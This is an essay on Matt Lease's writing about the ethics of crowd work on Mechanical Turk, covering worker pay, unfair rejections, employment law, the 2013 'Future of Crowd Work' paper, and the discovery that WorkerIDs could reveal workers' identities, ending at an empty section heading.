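# Matt Lease on the Ethics and Future of Crowd Work

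## Crowd work and the ethical questions Lease raised, 2011 to 2014

Crowd work is paid work that a dispersed group of people do online for whoever posts it. A laboratory with ten thousand photographs to label can post the job on a website, where strangers in many countries each do part of it. The best-known marketplace for such jobs was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon opened in 2005. Computing researchers soon began using it because they need many labelled examples to build and test their systems.

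Matt Lease, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin's School of Information, was one of these researchers. He used crowds to label data for search engines before he wrote about the workers' conditions. From 2011, first in a paper on the law and then in a series of talks, he asked what requesters (the people and organisations that post and pay for tasks) owe the workers who do them.

### How a task ran on Mechanical Turk

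The site closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs*, but its basic procedure had changed little since Lease first described it. A requester divided a job into microtasks that each took seconds or minutes, such as labelling an image or translating a sentence. The requester chose how many workers should do each task and how much each would earn, and Amazon added a surcharge, which Lease (2011) gave as 10 per cent. A worker picked a task, did it and submitted the result. The requester then either approved the work and paid the worker, or rejected it and paid nothing. Rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of past work that requesters had accepted, which other requesters used to decide who could do their tasks.

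The requester made nearly every decision in this sequence, setting the price, writing the instructions and judging the finished work. The worker could decline a task, but had to finish it before learning whether it would pay. Amazon described the site in its terms of use as a "venue" and took no part in dealings between requesters and workers unless it was itself the requester. As a result, workers had no guarantee of payment for work properly done, no union and no channel for seeking redress, as the language-technology researchers Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011) pointed out in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*.

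### What the law might require

*Look Before You Leap*, a 2011 conference paper by Wolfson and Lease, was Lease's first long treatment of crowd work, and it took the requester's point of view. It covered five areas of American law that could cause trouble for requesters: employment, patents, data security, copyright and the sale of securities. Employment law matters most to workers, because their legal status determines what they can demand.

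The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 gives employees the right to the federal minimum wage ($7.25 an hour in 2011) and overtime pay, and it sets special rules for children. Independent contractors, who are in business for themselves, have none of these protections. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned less than $2 an hour on average, so employee status would have more than tripled the typical worker's pay.

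Congress never said clearly who counts as an employee, so courts have built tests. The commonest has seven factors, and no single one is decisive:

- how integral the work is to the employer's business
- how long the relationship lasts
- whether the worker had to invest in equipment or materials
- how much control the employer has
- the worker's opportunity for profit and loss
- how much skill and competition there is in the market for the work
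- whether the worker is an independent business organisation

Judges decide whether someone is an employee by looking at the actual working relationship. The Supreme Court has held that people may be employees even when both sides agree that they are contractors, so a platform cannot settle the question by having everyone click "I agree".

Wolfson and Lease applied the test to two platforms. On Mechanical Turk, workers used their own computers, were paid by the job, and usually dealt with a requester only briefly. Two legal scholars, Alek Felstiner and Miriam Cherry, had argued that these workers might still qualify as employees, and Felstiner pointed to those who repeatedly returned to the same requester. Wolfson and Lease thought a court was unlikely to agree. They saw a stronger case on oDesk, a marketplace for skilled freelancers. Employers there often paid by the hour, could keep the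 same person across projects, and had software that logged keystrokes and took screenshots and webcam pictures. Even so, Wolfson and Lease reached no firm conclusion about whether any kind of crowd worker was an employee.

Their reading of "control" is open to doubt. They took it to mean supervision during the work, and by that measure a requester on Mechanical Turk had very little. But they gave no weight to the requester's power to refuse payment afterwards and damage the worker's access to other jobs, which provides a good deal of control even without supervision.

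The contractor label also has a disadvantage for requesters, discussed in the part on copyright. An employer owns what an employee creates on the job, but a contractor normally keeps the copyright unless a written agreement transfers it. To decide who counts as an employee for copyright purposes, courts use a separate list of twelve factors from a 1989 Supreme Court case, in which a sculptor who worked mostly unsupervised kept the copyright in a statue that a charity had commissioned. By the same reasoning, a small firm that buys a logo from the crowd without a contract may have no right to reproduce it. If many people contribute to one work and intend their parts to merge, each may own a share of the whole.

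Patents carry a similar risk, because leaving an inventor off the application can make the patent unenforceable, and anyone who contributes to the conception of an invention is an inventor. Someone who solves an open problem for a prize would probably count as an inventor, but someone who carries out research tasks under direction probably would not.

The section on data security deals with risks to customers. In 2006, AOL released 20 million search queries from 650,000 users for research, and reporters showed that they could still identify individuals from the supposedly anonymous records. Netflix cancelled a second public contest after researchers similarly identified people in its film ratings data. Lease returned to the problem of identification in 2013, this time for workers. Securities law may also apply to crowdfunding, since a person who raises money by promising a share of the profits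 may be selling an investment that the law requires them to register.

The paper's advice was "In short, do not panic!" It recommended that requesters monitor the law, define relationships by contract before work starts, and be open about what they expect and what they do with data. Wolfson followed up in a 2012 thesis with a content analysis of several platforms' terms of use.

Fort and colleagues had already heard of a university legal department that refused to let grant money go to Mechanical Turk, for fear that people who worked on the platform for months would claim employee status and benefits. A lawsuit soon followed, against a different company. Christopher Otey sued CrowdFlower, which distributed microtasks, in a federal court in California on behalf of himself and others in his position. The crowdwork-ethics reading list, *Readings* (2013), includes the complaint in *Otey v. CrowdFlower*.

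### Price, consent and free choice

A requester could follow all of that advice and still treat workers badly. In his talks from 2012 to 2014, Lease turned to the ethics of crowd work, mostly by asking questions.

One question was about pay. In *Toward Effective & Sustainable Online Crowd Work*, a 2014 talk at Microsoft, Lease observed that the debate over pay had centred on the trade-off between quality and cost. That framing does little to help workers. Fort and colleagues cite many articles that found no correlation between the reward and the quality of the result, and if that is right, a requester who cares only about quality has no reason to pay more. The case for higher pay then rests on fairness alone, and Lease asked what "fair" means in a global economy. According to the surveys that Fort and colleagues used, about half of the workforce was in India by May 2010, so five cents for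 a sentence was worth very different amounts to workers doing the same task in different countries. Fort and colleagues were sure that the going rate was unfair, but they didn't say what rate would be fair.

Lease also asked whether it is better to pay nothing, as projects that rely on volunteers or games do. The question raises a real difficulty. Fort and colleagues recommend several "non-exploitative" alternatives, including games with a purpose, in which players produce language data for fun. A requester who switches from five-cent tasks to such a game avoids the criticism while paying people less.

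The best defence of the game is that nobody depends on it for a living. By contrast, about 20 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers in the surveys called it their primary source of income, and Fort and colleagues calculated that this minority did more than a third of the tasks. The crowd was therefore not just hobbyists with time to kill, but the figures don't show that these workers would gain if the badly paid tasks went away. When Amazon announced the closure in 2026, the worker and organiser Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, called the pay meagre but also objected to its disappearance at a month's notice.

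Consent is harder to judge when workers see only a small part of a job. Lease spoke of new "dirty" digital jobs, including content moderation, creating online accounts and solving captchas, the distorted letters or picture puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. A worker may think a captcha is a harmless puzzle when the requester is using it to open thousands of fake accounts. Lease noted that such work could serve fraud, cyber-crime or cyber-warfare, and that workers typically do not give informed consent to it. Fair pay would not solve this problem, because workers still would not know what they were being paid to help do.

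Lease asked, "How do we know work is freely chosen?", with refugees, prisoners and children in mind. A requester on Mechanical Turk saw little more than a WorkerID, a string of letters and numbers, and could not tell from it whether someone else was forcing the worker or keeping the earnings. Coercion by another person is the extreme case, but circumstances can also limit a worker's choice. Kauffman took up the work in 2015 because an illness meant she had to earn from home, and she writes that she "had no meaningful choice" about the low pay. A check for prisoners or children would not have detected her situation.

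### The cost of a wrong rejection

Lease's talks also dealt with rejection, where the imbalance of power is easiest to quantify. Suppose a requester pays workers five cents per image to identify birds that look alike, and gives each image to five workers, a usual precaution against careless answers. The requester treats the majority's answer as correct and rejects the rest. On two hundred images, most workers guess the common species, while one who knows birds gives the right answer and has it rejected.

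She loses $10 because of a mistake that was not hers. If requesters had approved 980 of her previous 1,000 tasks, her approval rate drops from 98 per cent to just under 82 (980 out of 1,200). She can no longer work for a requester who demands 95 per cent, and she needs 3,200 approvals in a row to reach that rate again. At five cents each, that is $160 worth of work.

The requester has saved $10 and still has the worker's labels, since nobody can judge work without seeing it. The requester has also discarded two hundred correct answers and has no way of noticing. Checking work against gold labels, which are answers known in advance, helps only if the gold labels are right, because one wrong gold label penalises every worker who labelled that image correctly.

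Turkopticon was an attempt to make requesters bear some of this cost. Silberman, who built it with the researcher Lilly Irani in 2008, described it in *Dynamics and governance of crowd work markets* as "an employer reputation system". Workers rated requesters on the site, and others could read the ratings before accepting a task, so a requester who habitually rejected work unfairly risked losing good workers. It would not have got the bird expert her $10 back, though, and it worked only if enough people wrote reviews and enough others could afford to turn down tasks from badly rated requesters.

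Ratings did not solve the problem. Kauffman, who became an organiser with Turkopticon in 2020, lists mass rejections and account suspensions by faulty algorithms among the troubles it was still dealing with. By then Turkopticon was a worker-run advocacy organisation whose organisers took proposals to Amazon's teams. Irani's *Turkopticon* traces this change from 2009 to 2024.

### "Learn, share, act"

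Lease took a position between apathy and alarm. He warned requesters against "just in-time compliance", meaning that they should not wait for a regulator before thinking about the ethics of crowd work. He also reminded computer scientists that members of the Association for Computing Machinery, their main professional society, had already promised to avoid harm and be fair by accepting its code, and he quoted a passage on outsourcing that mentions exploitation. But he called for "win-win solutions" and did not ask anyone to leave Mechanical Turk.

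Lease's advice was to learn about the work and the workers, for instance from surveys, to share the findings by publishing them, and to act, which meant to "find ways to make the 'right' thing preferable". Learning and sharing depend on requesters who already care. Acting is the most demanding of the three because it means changing incentives, and Turkopticon is a fair example.

Lease referred his audiences to sharper critics than himself, including Silberman, who opened his newsletter on the ethics of crowd work by complaining that published research had hardly discussed the subject. Silberman and Irani had also written critically about the invisibility of workers on Mechanical Turk. This invisibility was evident in the field's own vocabulary. Wolfson and Lease had noted that some researchers called workers "human processing units", by analogy with a computer's processor.

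Fort and colleagues went furthest, calling Mechanical Turk "an unregulated labor marketplace" and rejecting the usual excuse that pay was low because so many people were willing to work. They estimated that only 15,059 to 42,912 of the more than 500,000 registered workers were active. That range is less certain than its exact figures make it look, because it depends on multiplying the number of visible tasks by 8.5 to allow for those a tracking site had missed. They also gave an explanation for low pay that does not depend on this estimate. Requesters could not tell careful workers from cheats, so they offered everyone what a cheat's work was worth, and the careful workers gradually left.

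Fort and colleagues also saw a problem that Lease's three verbs do not cover. Once some laboratories produce data at a tenth of the old cost, funding agencies will expect that price, and a researcher who wants to pay workers properly will lose the grant to one who does not. They therefore also urged researchers to press funders to require fair labour practices in any crowdsourced experiment, along with approval by an institutional review board, the university committee that oversees research on human subjects.

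## "The Future of Crowd Work", 2013

While giving these talks, Lease also joined seven other researchers in trying to describe what good crowd work would look like. *The Future of Crowd Work*, by Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, asked whether we can foresee a crowd workplace "in which we would want our children to participate". Seven of the eight authors worked at universities, and the eighth, John Horton, worked at oDesk. The lead author, Aniket Kittur, said in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement (2013) that when his daughter was born he had asked himself whether he would be proud to see her become a crowd worker.

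The authors left the meaning of "we" open on purpose. They wanted readers with different values and from different cultures to consider the question for themselves, and they thought anyone could answer it, with or without children. The drawback is that a professor in Texas and a parent in a town with no jobs can both answer honestly and disagree, because each compares crowd work with a different alternative. In their conclusion, the authors described "we" as the people with a stake in crowd work, including requesters, workers and researchers, but those groups often want different things.

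### What the authors feared

Kittur and colleagues thought crowd work could bring income to places with stagnant economies, but they saw a serious risk that requesters would treat it purely as a source of cheap results. They cited reports that Mechanical Turk paid about $2 an hour on average, without benefits. They also worried about deskilling. Once a requester cuts transcription or copy-editing into small enough pieces, novices can do a trained person's work without learning the trade. They compared this to Taylorism, Frederick Taylor's method of dividing factory work into small, timed operations. Requesters who never meet the workers may come to see them as interchangeable and assume they will cheat, and workers may become equally cynical about requesters.

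The $2 figure may be too low. Silberman helped write a 2010 paper that put the average at just under $2, and workers criticised it vigorously. In his dissertation, *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work* (2015), he explained why they may have been right. A survey that pays little attracts people who accept low pay, while a small group of professionals, many of whom reported earning $6 to $12 an hour, did most of the work on the site. Suppose nine casual workers each work one hour at $2, and a tenth works forty hours at $8. The average worker earns $2.60 an hour, but the average hour of work pays about $6.90. Even the higher figure is below the American minimum wage.

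### The crowd as a computer

Kittur and colleagues built a framework on the comparison of workers to computer processors. In a distributed computing system, a program splits a large calculation into parts, sends them to many processors and combines the results. It has to share out a limited number of processors, reassign a part if its processor fails or takes too long, and run the parts in the right order, because some need the results of others. Managers face much the same problems when they assign staff to meet a deadline, or when nobody can write the chapters of a book until someone has settled its structure. The framework therefore combines ideas from computing with research on organisations.

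"The Future of Crowd Work" also describes how workers differ from computer processors. Processors are usually reliable and need no motivation, while workers can misunderstand a task, lose interest or leave, and the requester can't easily see how they are working. Workers also risk going unpaid, because a requester who breaks a promise to pay faces few penalties. In 2013, requesters hired people because they could do complex and creative work that no machine could match.

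Silberman thought the comparison itself could do damage. Mechanical Turk let requesters post tasks and decide on payment through software, so a requester could manage thousands of people without dealing with any of them directly. He warned that this made it easy to forget that the workers were people, and urged researchers who apply computational theories to crowd work to consider the risks "with extreme care".

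### One job through the twelve areas

The framework has twelve research areas. To see what they would change, suppose the requester with the look-alike birds now has ten thousand photographs. On Mechanical Turk, the requester would probably rely on majority votes again.

Six of the areas concern the work process:

- **Workflow** divides the job into stages. One worker discards photographs with no bird in them, another outlines the bird, and another names the species.
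- **Task assignment** determines who gets which photograph. The authors left open whether workers should choose tasks or the platform should hand them out.
- **Hierarchy** lets a worker who has proved good at gulls review the gulls that others disagree about.
- **Real-time response** matters if a ranger needs an answer while the bird is still in view. Researchers had already gathered a crowd in two or three seconds by paying people a little to stay on call.
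- **Synchronous collaboration** allows two labellers who disagree to look at the photograph together.
- **Quality control** checks the labels against gold labels or other workers' answers. A platform can also monitor how people work, as oDesk did with its screenshots, but the authors warned that this raises concerns about privacy and autonomy.

Three areas in "The Future of Crowd Work" concern computation. In "crowds guiding AIs", the finished labels train a program to recognise birds. In "AIs guiding crowds", software helps to manage the work, for instance by sending a difficult photograph to the workers most likely to identify it. The third area is the platform, which connects requesters and workers and whose design affects how much power each side has.

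The remaining areas, job design, reputation and motivation, concern the workers themselves. A better-designed job might give a labeller all the photographs from one nature reserve and explain what they are for. That would also help with Lease's worry about consent, since a worker who knows the purpose of a job can refuse it. "The Future of Crowd Work" acknowledges, however, that requesters sometimes have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A better reputation system would show that the bird expert is reliable on gulls, which an approval rate cannot do, but she would lose some privacy as it showed more about her. Motivation includes pay, recognition and the feeling that the work is useful.

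The bird expert would do much better under this arrangement than under a simple majority vote, but it would take the requester more effort to set up. "The Future of Crowd Work" argued to requesters that the effort would bring better results and make more complex work possible.

### What the workers said

The authors knew crowd work as requesters, designers and platform staff, so they surveyed workers. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk who had more than 500 approved tasks and paid each $2 to comment on the twelve areas. Fifty-two workers in the United States and 52 in India replied. The authors dropped four incomplete or inconsistent responses, leaving 100. At $2, anyone who spent 17 minutes or more on the survey earned less than the American minimum wage.

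Many workers complained about unclear tasks. "Too often the job itself is badly designed or is messed up", one wrote. Kittur and colleagues agreed, and called it a myth that bad work comes mostly from lazy, stupid or deceitful workers. Instructions were often ambiguous, and some tasks had bugs that made them impossible to finish. Gold labels could be more subjective than requesters realised, so requesters rejected good work by mistake. Workers also complained about colleagues who cheated, and one warned that people "collude to agree on wrong answers", which a majority vote cannot detect.

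Not everyone wanted the changes that "The Future of Crowd Work" proposed. One worker liked Mechanical Turk because it seemed to have no hierarchy: "Anyone can be their own boss." Of all the areas, using crowds to train AI excited workers least. The paper suggested they might have good reason, since workers "may end up training machines to replace them".

"The Future of Crowd Work" describes its survey as informal and relatively small. The survey left out newcomers and anyone who had given up after a few early rejections. The paper quotes individual comments and mostly gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how common each view was. The workers were also responding to a list that researchers had already drawn up, which gave them only a limited say.

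### Three design goals

"The Future of Crowd Work" called crowd work "largely a dead-end job", and its most ambitious goal was to give workers a career ladder. A worker might begin as an untrusted beginner, then become a trusted worker, an hourly contractor, and finally an employee. Trusted workers could create gold labels, test new tasks, and train or manage others, and would earn more for their skills. Their credentials would have to be transferable, or a worker whose platform closes, as Mechanical Turk did, would have to start again at the bottom.

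The ladder has two weaknesses. Under the law that Wolfson and Lease described, only employees have a right to the minimum wage and overtime pay, so a worker would get those protections only on the last step. A crowd also needs fewer managers than labellers, so a ladder can make crowd work a good career for some people while most stay where they were.

Better task design through communication was a more modest goal and easier to act on. Platforms could offer templates based on successful tasks, teach requesters about common mistakes, and have trusted workers test tasks before they go live. In the bird job, a tester might point out that two species look identical in poor light and that the form needs a "cannot tell" option. Workers also asked for live chat with requesters and for feedback during or just after a task. "The Future of Crowd Work" supported more communication but noted that live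 chat would require requesters to be present during the work.

The last goal was for workers to learn on the job. "The Future of Crowd Work" cited Duolingo, a website where people learned languages by doing exercises, and suggested that paid tasks could teach skills in a similar way. Software could give a labeller harder birds to identify as she improved and award a credential once she had mastered them. It could also use her labels to automate some of the simpler tasks. Automating those tasks is in tension with the career ladder, because the next beginner would have started with them.

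### Does better design give workers any power?

A requester could follow all this advice and still refuse to pay for good work. Silberman responded directly to Kittur and colleagues in an undated draft, *Designs for a future crowd work market*. He found their pessimistic scenario easier to imagine than their hopeful one, partly because it already existed on Mechanical Turk.

In the finished dissertation, Silberman attributed the outcomes workers considered unfair mainly to requesters' "significant unchecked power", above all the power to reject work. Amazon ran the site with fewer than a dozen staff, too few to settle disputes. Clearer instructions would prevent some honest mistakes, but would not stop a requester from rejecting work to get it for free.

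Silberman proposed a market design of his own. If a requester rejected work and stood by the decision, the worker could appeal to a panel of workers and requesters. The panel could overturn the rejection and pay the worker from money the requester had set aside in advance. The bird expert might then recover her $10. But Silberman did not expect good features to be enough, because requesters are the paying customers and a platform will always be tempted to favour them. He therefore wanted workers to have formal power over how the market was designed and run, and suggested that a cooperative or nonprofit might suit this better than a venture-backed company.

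History gives some support to this view. In *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework*, Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi compared crowd work with older jobs that paid by the item instead of by the hour. Michael Bernstein had also co-written the 2013 paper. One case in their comparison is the nineteenth-century astronomer George Airy, who divided long calculations into simple sums and posted them to young men with a basic knowledge of mathematics. Two of them did each calculation and another person compared the answers, much as a requester compares labels. Airy dismissed these workers when they reached 23, and they then struggled to find jobs where their experience counted. They had also had little contact with one another, which made it hard to organise.

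The young women who made matches in London organised a strike in 1888 after their employer arbitrarily docked a worker's pay, a grievance similar to having a task rejected. Over the next thirty years, union membership in Britain rose from 20 per cent of eligible workers to more than 60 per cent. Alkhatib and colleagues identified a major obstacle to organising online. Pieceworkers could block the entrance to a factory and persuade others to join them. Online workers could use Turkopticon to warn others about a requester, but they have no way to stop anyone else from accepting a task, so they cannot enforce a strike.

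Alkhatib and colleagues suggested that a platform could let groups of workers collectively reject a task. That might help, but the platform would first have to agree to build this feature, which is the difficulty Silberman had identified. They concluded that piecework had led to exploitation when there were no adequate norms and policies, and that it could do so again.

Kittur and colleagues had already made some of these points. They wrote that negotiating "the balance of power between interested parties" was central to platforms, and they called for better systems for reporting abuses by requesters. They expected that governments might regulate platforms, for instance by limiting the use of independent contractors for regular work. They wrote that a good future for crowd work would need labour regulation, although this was outside the usual work of scientists and designers. They also noted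 that Taylorism had given way to better jobs only after decades and "protracted struggles by workers".

These remarks answer the charge that "The Future of Crowd Work" overlooked power, but the paper's practical programme does little about it. Power is not one of the twelve areas, and none of the three goals changes who decides whether a worker gets paid. The best defence of the programme is that skills and a transferable reputation give workers some leverage, because they make workers harder to replace and better able to leave a bad requester. That leverage mostly helps people who have already advanced. The objection holds for beginners, who have the least to bargain with.

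### Skilled work and advancement by 2026

Some data labelling for AI is now skilled and well paid. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that start-ups such as Surge AI, Turing and Mercor hire white-collar professionals to train AI systems, usually as contractors. In 2025, according to figures from the recruitment company HireArt in Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing*, generalists in the United States earned $12.50 to $15.50 an hour, while top medical experts earned from $60 to more than $180.

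One reason is that language models can now do much of the simple labelling. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a method in which several models label the same material and experts answer questions about the cases where the models disagree. The models then use those answers to revise the codebook, the written rules for labelling. A small amount of expert input produced a codebook that worked better than one experts had written by hand. This is close to what the 2013 paper called "crowds guiding AIs", except that a few experts have replaced the crowd. It also has a familiar weakness. If every model mistakes the rare bird for the common one, the models agree and nobody asks the expert.

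Crowd work has not disappeared, however. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for experts to make judgments that affect safety, but says that crowdsourcing is often the only feasible way to collect people's preferences between AI answers on a large scale. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), underpaid platform workers still do most of the labour behind AI, and *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) notes that companies usually outsource labelling to low-income countries. Skilled labelling has grown alongside this low-paid work. Alkhatib and colleagues had thought such a split possible, with flexible careers in rich countries and unskilled piecework in poorer ones.

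Some earlier crowd workers had degrees. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that in 2022 Anthropic relied mainly on experienced American workers from Mechanical Turk to judge its models' answers, and that more than 70 per cent of its labellers had an undergraduate or master's degree. For later models, Anthropic used outside companies that find and manage the workers. A degree alone therefore does not explain the higher rates paid to people with specific professional knowledge.

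It is harder to tell whether workers can advance, because nobody seems to have tracked a group of labellers over time. Recruitment practices give some indirect evidence. According to the investment analysts at Contrary Research, Mercor offers access to more than 30,000 experts in fields such as medicine, law and banking, and selects them through a 20-minute interview with an AI system that also reviews their résumés. A doctor can pass that interview with no labelling experience and join at the contractor step of the 2013 ladder. A generalist on $15 an hour cannot reach the doctor's rate by labelling more carefully, because that rate depends on medical training.

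*AssurAI* (2025), an account of building a Korean dataset for testing AI safety, shows a similar division. Five research laboratories wrote the first 10 per cent of the data, which served as the gold standard, and crowd workers produced the rest. The project recruited people with labelling experience and trained them intensively, so they learned on the job. But outside experts created the gold labels, a task Kittur and colleagues had hoped experienced crowd workers would one day do.

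## "Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous", 2013

In early 2013 it emerged that requesters on Mechanical Turk could find out far more about workers than most workers realised. Requesters normally saw only a 14-character WorkerID, so many people assumed that workers were anonymous. Researchers also described them this way. For example, *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (2010), a study of the site's changing workforce, refers in its abstract to "thousands of anonymous workers".

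Rob Miller, a computer scientist at MIT, came across a public Amazon profile that showed his full name and was tied to his Mechanical Turk account. His discovery, described in The Verge's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers not as anonymous as they think*, led him and eight colleagues to look for more. In *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous*, Lease, Hullman and colleagues (2013) showed how a feature of the site's design could expose personal information about many workers. They had found the problem during the conference at which Kittur and colleagues presented "The Future of Crowd Work", and published the paper on 6 March.

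### From a WorkerID to a name

Amazon used the same identifier for a person's Mechanical Turk account and customer profile. The College of New Jersey (TCNJ) IRB explains the consequences with an invented customer, Jane Doe, in *Mechanical Turk (MTurk) for Online Research* (2018). Jane opens an Amazon account to shop and later uses the same email address to register for Mechanical Turk. Amazon gives her the identifier MT8936XJUB9352 for both. Her profile page's web address includes this identifier, so anyone who has it can look for the page.

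Suppose Jane answers a survey about her drinking. The researcher never asks for her name, but the results include her WorkerID because the researcher needs it to pay her. Anyone who sees the results can paste the ID into a search engine. According to UT Austin News' *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All*, such searches often led to a worker's product reviews, ratings and wish lists, and often to the worker's name and photograph. Jane's reviews might mention her town or her job even if her profile gave no name.

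AOL had at least replaced its users' names with numbers that didn't identify them anywhere else, so reporters had to identify people from their searches. A WorkerID made much of that work unnecessary. Workers who kept a separate Amazon account for Mechanical Turk, or who had an empty profile, revealed much less.

### How many workers were exposed

The Verge reported that about half of Mechanical Turk's 500,000 workers had public Amazon profiles and that about 30 per cent showed a first and last name. These were the researchers' estimates, but The Verge did not explain how they had chosen which workers to check. It is also unclear whether the 30 per cent refers to all workers or only to those with profiles. Out of every 1,000 workers, the first reading would mean 300 showed their full names, and the second would mean 150.

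The estimates also do not mean that 250,000 people were doing crowd work with exposed profiles. Fort and colleagues had calculated that fewer than one in ten registered workers was active, and active workers may have had more or less information on their profiles than people who signed up and left.

The researchers also surveyed 1,000 workers. Eighty per cent either thought that requesters had no access to their real names or were unsure, and 95 per cent put a relatively high value on keeping their names secure. The 80 per cent combines two answers, so most workers did not necessarily believe they were anonymous, but at most one in five thought that requesters could see their names.

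### The risks to workers, researchers and Amazon

A requester who can identify a worker can take a dispute beyond the platform. *Privacy Violations in Crowd Work* (2017), by Xia, Wang and colleagues, reports a survey in which one worker said that a man had complained about a rejection, and the requester used his email address to find his Facebook account and left harassing comments there and on Twitter. The story is second-hand and the requester did not need a WorkerID, but a WorkerID that led to a name would have served the same purpose.

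The immediate problem for researchers was that they had promised participants anonymity they could not guarantee. Lease told UT Austin News that universities could keep using Mechanical Turk, but that researchers and participants had to recognise that participants might not be anonymous, including in studies already under way. He had earlier worried about informed consent when requesters hid the purpose of a task, but here even well-meaning researchers had not known they were asking people to risk being identified.

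In a message to information scientists, also headed *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous*, Lease (2013) raised the possibility that the discovery could change which projects an IRB had to review. The federal rules on human subjects cover research that obtains identifiable private information about living people. If WorkerIDs led to names and wish lists, a laboratory that paid workers to label photographs might be holding identifiable information about each of them, even if it had thought of them only as suppliers.

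Amazon risked losing workers' trust and possibly facing action under consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of that law in the United States, can act against practices likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. Lease pointed out that the site identified workers and requesters to each other only by these codes, which gave workers some basis for expecting privacy. Amazon could reply that workers had published the reviews and names themselves. Amazon also states in its terms of use that a worker's account "is linked to your Amazon.com customer account". But a worker could easily take that to be about signing in, and would not learn from it that a stranger with her WorkerID might find her profile. The legal argument is therefore plausible, though a worker would have to show that Amazon had misled her as a consumer. That might be easier here than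 in a dispute over pay, since the exposed profile belonged to her shopping account.

### Amazon's answer

Lease spoke to the Amazon vice-president responsible for Mechanical Turk on 5 March, the day before the paper came out. Three days later he told members of his earlier crowdsourcing workshops that Amazon seemed unlikely to fix the problem "at the system level". Amazon staff expected instead to teach workers how their information was connected, so that workers could choose what to put in their profiles.

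The advice would help workers who heard it in time, but it would not recover information someone had already copied, and it left workers to deal with a link Amazon had made. Amazon had a practical reason to keep WorkerIDs stable, because requesters used them to pay bonuses and to stop people taking the same study twice. But it could have changed the identifier in the profile addresses, which requesters did not need.

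Lease and colleagues made recommendations to workers, requesters and Amazon, including that Amazon give clearer warnings. They also started a grass-roots effort to tell workers and researchers about the problem, and alerted the IRBs at their own universities. Lease's most specific request was that nobody post WorkerIDs online. He asked colleagues to spread the word by email and Twitter and to contact anyone who had already posted them. Some workers had explicitly asked people not to publish their IDs, which Lease saw as a reason not to post them even if Amazon fixed the flaw.

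The advice was sensible because researchers could follow it without waiting for Amazon. But it could not stop a requester who wanted to identify a worker, since every requester received WorkerIDs with the finished work.

### University rules and masking tools

University guidance turned the finding into instructions for designing a study. The TCNJ IRB, which adapted its version from guidance at Berkeley, recommends that researchers use Mechanical Turk to recruit people but host the survey elsewhere. Amazon then never receives the answers. The college may treat such a survey as generally anonymous if it meets four conditions:

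- the survey does not ask for WorkerIDs or other identifying information
- nobody could identify a participant from the answers themselves
- the survey site does not record IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet
- every participant gets the same completion code to enter on Mechanical Turk as proof for payment

A participant can pass the shared code to a friend who never took the survey, and the researcher cannot tell which answers came from whom. But this also protects workers from rejection, because a researcher who cannot match an answer to a WorkerID cannot refuse to pay for it, or reward it if it is particularly good.

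The college also warns that a worker who replies to a requester's email reveals her email address and perhaps her name. One worker surveyed by Xia and colleagues had used Mechanical Turk's contact form, assuming Amazon would hide his email address. "I still can't comprehend how Amazon allows this", he wrote.

Other researchers kept the WorkerIDs but disguised them. In *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs*, Robinson (2016) announced a tool from TurkPrime, a service for running studies on Mechanical Turk that later became CloudResearch. The tool replaces each WorkerID in the downloaded results with a code. The researcher can use the code to pay a bonus or exclude someone from a later study, so the company must be able to turn it back into the WorkerID. CloudResearch's help page, *Anonymize Worker IDs*, presents the tool partly as a way to ease IRBs' concerns.

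Patrick Sadil wrote a script, described in *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*, that replaces WorkerIDs with codes without an intermediary. It uses a keyed hash, a formula that combines each ID with a secret key to produce a code that nobody can practically reverse. The same ID and key always give the same code, so the researcher can still recognise a returning participant. The key has to stay secret, because anyone who had it and a list of WorkerIDs could run the IDs through the formula and look for matching codes.

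Both tools make it safer to share data. Neither changes what Amazon gives a requester in the first place.

### What workers reported

Xia and colleagues surveyed 435 workers in the summer of 2016, including 194 in the United States and 181 in India. About 13 per cent said they worried that someone might identify them, and 4.4 per cent, or roughly 19 people, reported that it had happened. Many more, 25.5 per cent, reported encountering tasks that asked for sensitive information. One worker had uploaded a picture of his health insurance card because the task paid $25.

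By this count, identification was the fourth most common privacy problem workers had experienced, after sensitive questions, spam and targeted advertising. The count is probably too low, because the questions were open-ended and workers mentioned only what came to mind. Workers also easily notice spam or a request for an insurance card, but they have no way of knowing that a requester has searched for their ID.

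Some answers are discouraging for Amazon's plan to educate workers. About 15 per cent had no particular expectations about privacy because they trusted Amazon or Mechanical Turk to protect them, and people who feel safe have little reason to check their profiles. Other workers saw a danger that the plan would not address. They had answered many surveys under one WorkerID, and anyone who combined those answers could build a detailed picture of them, even without an Amazon profile.

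The survey paid $1 and took 25 minutes on average, or $2.40 an hour before a 50-cent bonus that 18 people received. Low pay also matters for privacy, since workers who need the money find it harder to refuse an intrusive task. Shruti Sannon and Dan Cosley, who interviewed 14 Mechanical Turk workers for a 2019 paper, found that workers weighed the pay against the sensitivity of the request and what they knew of the requester. Some protected themselves by abandoning a task, which meant losing the time they had spent on it, or by giving false information, which risked a rejection.

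### Did Amazon break the link?

No public evidence settles whether WorkerIDs still lead to customer profiles. A worker told Xia and colleagues in 2016 that Amazon used the same ID for shopping accounts and that it was "quite easy" to find a name and location. The TCNJ IRB described the link as current in 2018, and Iowa State University's undated *MTurk guidance* does too. Both cite the 2013 paper, so they may have repeated its finding without rechecking it.

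Sadil searched for his own WorkerID and found nothing, but he was a fairly new worker and thought his ID might not have spread online yet. A better test would be to compare a worker's ID with the address of her Amazon profile. Amazon states in its terms that the two accounts are linked, but it could link them internally and still use different public identifiers.

The question still matters after Mechanical Turk's closure because Amazon's shopping site remains open and old research files containing WorkerIDs still exist.

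### Reputation and anonymity

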